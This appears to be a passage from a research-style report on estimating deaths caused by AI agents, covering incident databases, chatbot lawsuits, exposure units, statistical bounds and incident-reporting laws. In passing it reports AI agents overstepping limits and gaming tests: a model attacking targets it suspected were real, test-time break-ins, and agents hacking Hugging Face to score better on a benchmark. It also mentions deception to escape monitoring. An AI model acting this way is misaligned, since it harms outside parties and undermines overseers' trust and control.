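3. **Statistical guesses are a poor substitute for judgment when information is missing.** In June 2022, a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, although that car was going too fast to do so. The two collided, and passengers in both were hurt. Cummings thought language models would have the same weakness because they can't tell whether their guesses are good enough. That is too strong now that AI writes most of the code at companies like the one He and colleagues studied. Mythos 5 did recognize that its targets might be real, and it attacked them anyway. In that case the problem was less a failure to notice uncertainty than a failure to act on it.

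4. **Maintaining AI matters as much as building it.** Cummings warns of "model drift", in which the world changes and a model's training data no longer match it. Agents can partly avoid this by looking up current information. They then depend on everyone else's maintenance too, as in Georgia, where an outdated version of a website was still handing out tokens. The lesson holds, but much of the maintenance is out of the developer's hands.

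5. **AI affects the whole system around it.** Driverless cars stop when they can't resolve a situation, which is sensible for one car. But a driver in San Francisco once got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection, and stopped cars have blocked emergency vehicles. This lesson carries over best. He and colleagues' company sped up one step, writing code, and overloaded the next one, review. The outage in February shows how agents that depend on the same model can all stop together.

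Cummings also concludes that companies should not police themselves. The record for AI agents is mixed. Anthropic found its four break-ins itself, although it took two searches, while an outside body found the nine runs in the UK tests.

She contrasts language models, which may produce nonsense, with cars, which can kill people. That contrast is weakening because language models now also control robots, so a misleading web page or a missing instruction could set a robot arm moving. The older safeguards apply again to those robots, since a personal lock on the power supply works regardless of the model's input.

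## How far past death rates can forecast deaths from AI agents

A forecast of deaths multiplies a death rate by the expected amount of use, and calculating a death rate requires figures for past deaths and past exposure. At least rough figures for both exist for factory robots. But most known deaths linked to AI software involve a different kind of product from AI agents, and companies publish very little about how much their agents do.

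### What the incident databases count

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). These figures count incidents, not deaths, and many of the incidents have little to do with autonomy. Entry 1697 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, concerns a California police officer who reportedly used a license-plate reader, which seems to have worked as designed, to track a woman he was seeing.

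The size of a database depends on its rules for what counts as an entry. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combines three databases, with 1,200, 1,478 and 7,027 entries. The largest is a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor gathers news articles and often lists the same event several times.

Entries in an incident monitor can far outnumber the individual cases they cover. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

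The AI Incident Database had the opposite problem, because its 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. A few of those entries covered whole groups of users or chatbots. To count deaths using these databases, a researcher has to read the entries, as Layne did for robots.

### Deaths that people link to chatbots

Most of the alleged deaths followed conversations with a chatbot. In February 2026, a California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit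 Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

That doesn't mean 33 deaths, because some plaintiffs are suing over psychological harm they survived, and a single event can lead to more than one suit. For example, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026, a judge declined to pause the federal case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge did not rule on what caused either death.

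Eight US states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT promoted or assisted violence and suicide, or failed to discourage them, and gave dangerous medical advice. Since the main charge is deception, the states might win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

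News coverage doesn't show whether chatbots caused these deaths either. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with complete data, 35 reported a suicide. The articles most often described the chatbot's role as "alleged", and only one relied on police or medical records. Most of the others used chat logs or screenshots, which can show what a chatbot wrote but not what would have happened without the chatbot. The review also can't show how common such deaths are, because journalists are more likely to cover a suicide than a conversation that helped someone.

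Deaths involving chatbots are a poor basis for forecasting deaths from agents. Typically, the chatbot produced words and the user acted. An agent can act without the user, for example by changing a setting on a machine. The risks overlap because an agent can also send harmful messages, but the safeguards differ. A chatbot needs to detect when a person is in crisis, while an agent may need a limit on which equipment it can reach.

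The state suits raise concerns about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or deceive people, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The suits cite an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to hack an outside company, Hugging Face, so they could do better on a cybersecurity test. The incident is not known to have caused any deaths.

The documented number of deaths caused by an AI agent's own actions appears to be zero. The true number could be higher. If a patient died because an agent entered the wrong dose in their record, for instance, the hospital might attribute the death to a clerical error.

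### How much people use agents

The only public figure for agent runs comes from testing. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Anthropic and other companies each do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused real harm.

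Dividing one figure by the other doesn't give a useful rate. "Tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 or 90,000, and "hundreds of thousands" could mean 200,000 or 900,000, so the result could be from 2 to 45 percent. Some of the incidents also happened in real use, while the runs are all tests. In some tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

Estimates for chatbots are better, and they show why exposure matters. Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's figures with data on web traffic to estimate how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and how often the chatbot responded badly:

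| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, but the share of conversations containing one fell by almost half. Someone who saw only the increase would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous to talk to.

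The estimates are rough. They assume that 0.15 percent of every company's users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week in both years, based on a single OpenAI figure. They also put weekly US users at 243 million by December 2025, about 70 percent of the population, which probably counts people more than once if they use several chatbots. The improvement in responses was measured in OpenAI's own tests, not by what happened to users. Mengesha and colleagues' model gives only a 59 percent chance that the harm per conversation fell while use grew.

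For agents, even the unit of exposure is unsettled. Suppose one company's agents do short tasks and another's do long ones, and each company has one serious accident per million runs:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | 6 minutes | 5 hours |
| Actions per run | 20 | 600 |
| Accidents per million runs | 1 | 1 |
| Accidents per million hours | 10 | 0.2 |
| Accidents per billion actions | 50 | 1.7 |

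The companies are equally safe per run, but the second is 50 times safer per hour and 30 times safer per action. Runs are a sensible unit if most accidents start with bad instructions, because each run gets one set of instructions. Actions are a better unit if every action carries its own risk. A run can also be hard to define, since hundreds of agents may work together on one task.

The most useful unit for forecasting deaths is probably an action that could hurt someone and that nobody can undo. Counting only these actions would leave out the millions that just read a file or edit a draft.

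### Choosing a comparison group

With no deaths of their own to count, agents need a comparison group, meaning past machines whose death rate might apply to them. The available rates use different units, and converting them to hours takes some assumptions:

| Group | Rate | Assumption | Per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial robots | 10 deaths per million robot-years | 4,000 hours a year | 2.5 deaths |
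| Fly-by-wire jets | 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights | 2 hours a flight | 20 fatal accidents |
| All US road traffic | 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles | 30 mph | 330 deaths |
| Partly automated cars | No sound rate | Mileage unpublished | Unknown |

The road figure is more than 100 times the robot figure, so the forecast would depend largely on which group it was based on. The jets' figure counts fatal accidents rather than deaths, and one accident can kill hundreds of people.

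The danger to people in an hour of operation also differs between the groups. A robot usually works behind a fence with nobody inside, while a car has at least one person on board and others nearby. An agent may be editing a spreadsheet that couldn't hurt anyone, or adjusting the pumps at a water plant.

It makes more sense to choose a comparison group by how a death would happen. For an agent that controls a robot arm, the death rate for robots is a reasonable start, because people would still get hurt mainly by entering the arm's reach. For an agent that relies on a person to catch its mistakes, the closest group is partly automated cars, which have no reliable death rate. Airliners are highly automated and have excellent data, but their low death rate reflects decades of certification, pilot training and accident investigation. A new technology may have more in common with the earliest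 jets, which had about 60 times as many fatal accidents per flight as fly-by-wire jets do now.

A forecaster can also break the risk into steps, which doesn't require a comparison group. Suppose agents complete a billion runs a year, and one run in 10,000 can affect something dangerous. If the agent makes a dangerous error in one in 1,000 of those runs, and one in 100 of those errors gets past every safeguard and kills someone, agents would cause one death a year.

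All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If each of the three chances could be ten times higher or lower, the forecast could be anywhere from one death in 1,000 years to 1,000 deaths a year. The extremes are unlikely, because mistakes in opposite directions would partly cancel out. The calculation is still useful for deciding what to measure first. For example, a company doesn't have to wait for an accident to count how many of its agents have access to dangerous equipment.

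### What a clean record can show

Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million independent runs without a death. By the rule of three, the death rate is probably no higher than 3 in 10 million runs. If use grows to a billion runs a year, a rate at that upper limit would mean 300 deaths a year. Lowering the limit to one death a year at that volume would take 3 billion runs without a death.

The rule also assumes that runs are independent. If they all use the same model, a rare trigger can make many of them fail together (a common-mode failure).

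Suppose the company's 10 million runs were spread over 100 days, or 100,000 a day. On one day in 1,000, on average, a shared source of data gives every agent a false reading, and 1 percent of that day's runs each kill one person. On such a day, 1,000 people would die. Averaged over time, this is one death per 100,000 runs, about 33 times the supposed upper bound. Yet the company would have a 90 percent chance (0.999^100) of getting through its first 100 days without a death.

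The bound fails because the company's 10 million runs amount to only 100 independent trials, one per day. By the rule of three, 100 days without a death show only that bad days probably make up no more than 3 percent of days. If 1 percent of runs on a bad day kill someone, the bound on the death rate is 3 percent of 1 percent, or 3 in 10,000 runs, which is 1,000 times higher than the original bound.

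Survey statisticians use a general formula for this problem. If n runs come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same group, the n runs give only about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. Here m is 100,000 and ρ works out to 0.01, so the 10 million runs are equivalent to about 10,000 independent ones. The rule of three then gives the same bound of 3 in 10,000.

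The company couldn't do this calculation from its own clean record, because it has never had a bad day and doesn't know whether 1 percent or 50 percent of runs would fail on one. The record therefore puts no limit on the size of the worst event, which depends on how many agents are running and what they can affect.

Some failures of past machines were triggered by a fault in one machine, and others by conditions that several machines shared. The 737 MAX crashes happened months apart because each required a bad sensor on one aircraft, but Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in clusters. AI agents that read the same web page or use the same tool could fail within minutes of each other anywhere in the world.

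Companies can limit the size of such an event by releasing updates gradually. If a faulty update reached only 1 percent of agents on its first day, a failure like the one in the example would kill about 10 people instead of 1,000. A gradual release wouldn't help against a trigger that affects every agent at once, such as a particular date. Limits on how many agents can control the same kind of equipment would help in both cases.

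### Whether small accidents predict large ones

Since deaths are rare, safety staff often track minor accidents instead. The idea goes back at least to 1931, when the insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If those proportions held everywhere, a company could estimate its deaths from the number of minor injuries.

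The mining industry's figures for 2025 suggest that a falling injury rate can't forecast catastrophes. The 26 companies in the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM) had 2.21 recordable injuries per million hours worked, the lowest rate on record and less than half the 5.07 of 2012, according to CIM Magazine's *ICMM highlights the need to strengthen critical controls*. That year, a fall of rock in Chile killed six people, and a sudden inflow of material at a mine in Indonesia killed seven. These were the members' first catastrophes since a dam collapsed at Brumadinho, Brazil, in 2019, according to OGN's *High-tech mining operations fail to stop deadly critical breakdowns*.

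ICMM also found no consistent link between injury rates and death rates across its members. Of the 14 companies with no deaths, five had more injuries per hour than average. A low injury rate can mean that workers aren't reporting minor injuries, as OGN points out, so a company with a high rate may just be recording injuries more honestly.

The same data partly support the opposing case. Deaths fell from 43 to 39 and fatal accidents fell by 24 percent, according to Mining Weekly's *ICMM calls for further action as fatalities among members remain relatively high* (2026). Of the 28 fatal accidents in 2025, 26 killed one person each. Injuries and ordinary fatal accidents therefore fell together, and the two disasters were the only exceptions. Still, deaths have generally risen since 2021, while the injury rate has reached a new low.

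The comparison between companies is also weaker than it looks. With 28 fatal accidents among 26 companies, about nine companies would have none by chance, even if all were the same size and equally dangerous. One year without a death is therefore little evidence of a company's safety, and a link between deaths and injury rates would be hard to see even if it existed.

Individual accidents provide the strongest argument for tracking minor incidents. The Fort Totten collision, the Turkish Airlines crash and Regina Elsea's death each followed earlier incidents that were caused by the same weakness but ended well, mostly because of luck or someone's quick reaction.

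Small incidents therefore help predict large ones when they share a cause, but the total number of small incidents is a poor predictor. Better gloves reduce cut fingers without changing the chance of a rockfall. Four types of hazard caused 34 of the 39 deaths in 2025, so mine operators who want to predict deaths should track failures of the safeguards against those hazards.

People can't forecast a fatal accident from earlier incidents, even ones with the same cause. Pilots had coped with false altimeter readings many times before the Turkish Airlines crash, but nobody could have worked out from those flights when a crew would fail to cope.

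A drop in agents' calendar mistakes is no reason to expect fewer deaths. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 wrong calendar entries a year and 10 unauthorized changes to equipment that could hurt someone. If the company halves the calendar mistakes, its incident count falls by about half, but the danger stays the same. The most informative of the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation are those in which an agent got past a barrier that would also be needed to stop a fatal action.

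### What reporting would make a forecast possible

In 2007, the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, called for better accident records. It wanted repositories of reports detailed enough to analyze trends and compare technologies, and it wanted software experts to help investigate failures of systems that include software. In 2021, Arnold and Toner urged governments and companies to share information about AI accidents and near misses.

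Some rules now exist, but they cover only part of this. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main ones:

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents", including a death that an AI system directly or indirectly led to | 10 days for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, otherwise 15 |
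| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", including loss of control of an advanced model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Uses California's definition | Takes effect in 2027 |

As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The California and New York laws apply to only a handful of developers and don't require public disclosure. The EU's reports go to different authorities, and nobody has the job of combining or publishing them.

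Near misses mostly fall outside these rules. The EU definition requires actual harm. California's includes some cases without harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic's four break-ins hurt nobody and happened during tests, so they might not have qualified under either law. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI, unlike more established high-risk industries, has no widely used system for reporting near misses.

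Developers can't rely only on automatic monitoring to find incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38 percent of the incidents. A reporting system would therefore need to accept reports from users and bystanders as well as companies.

A forecast would require four kinds of record:

- Exposure: how many runs, hours and irreversible actions agents complete, separated by model version and by the equipment or systems they can affect.
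- Harm: every death and serious injury in which an agent was involved, with an independent finding about the cause where possible.
- Near misses: cases in which a safeguard against serious harm failed, grouped by cause.
- Shared failures: which incidents had the same model, tool or trigger, and how many agents were running at the time.

The last of these requires a rule for counting. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model counts as one incident or many. For forecasting, it is best to record both the number of separate triggers, which shows how often such events happen, and the number of people each trigger harms, which shows how large the events can get.

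Mengesha and colleagues suggest that forecasters ask a question in a standard form: how many harmful events happen in a given period among a defined group with a defined opportunity for harm? For agents, a forecaster could ask, "Among runs in which an agent can change the settings of hospital equipment, how many injure a patient each year?" A hospital group could start answering that now from its own logs and patient records. It would probably learn about injuries long before it had enough deaths to calculate a death rate, as Waymo did.
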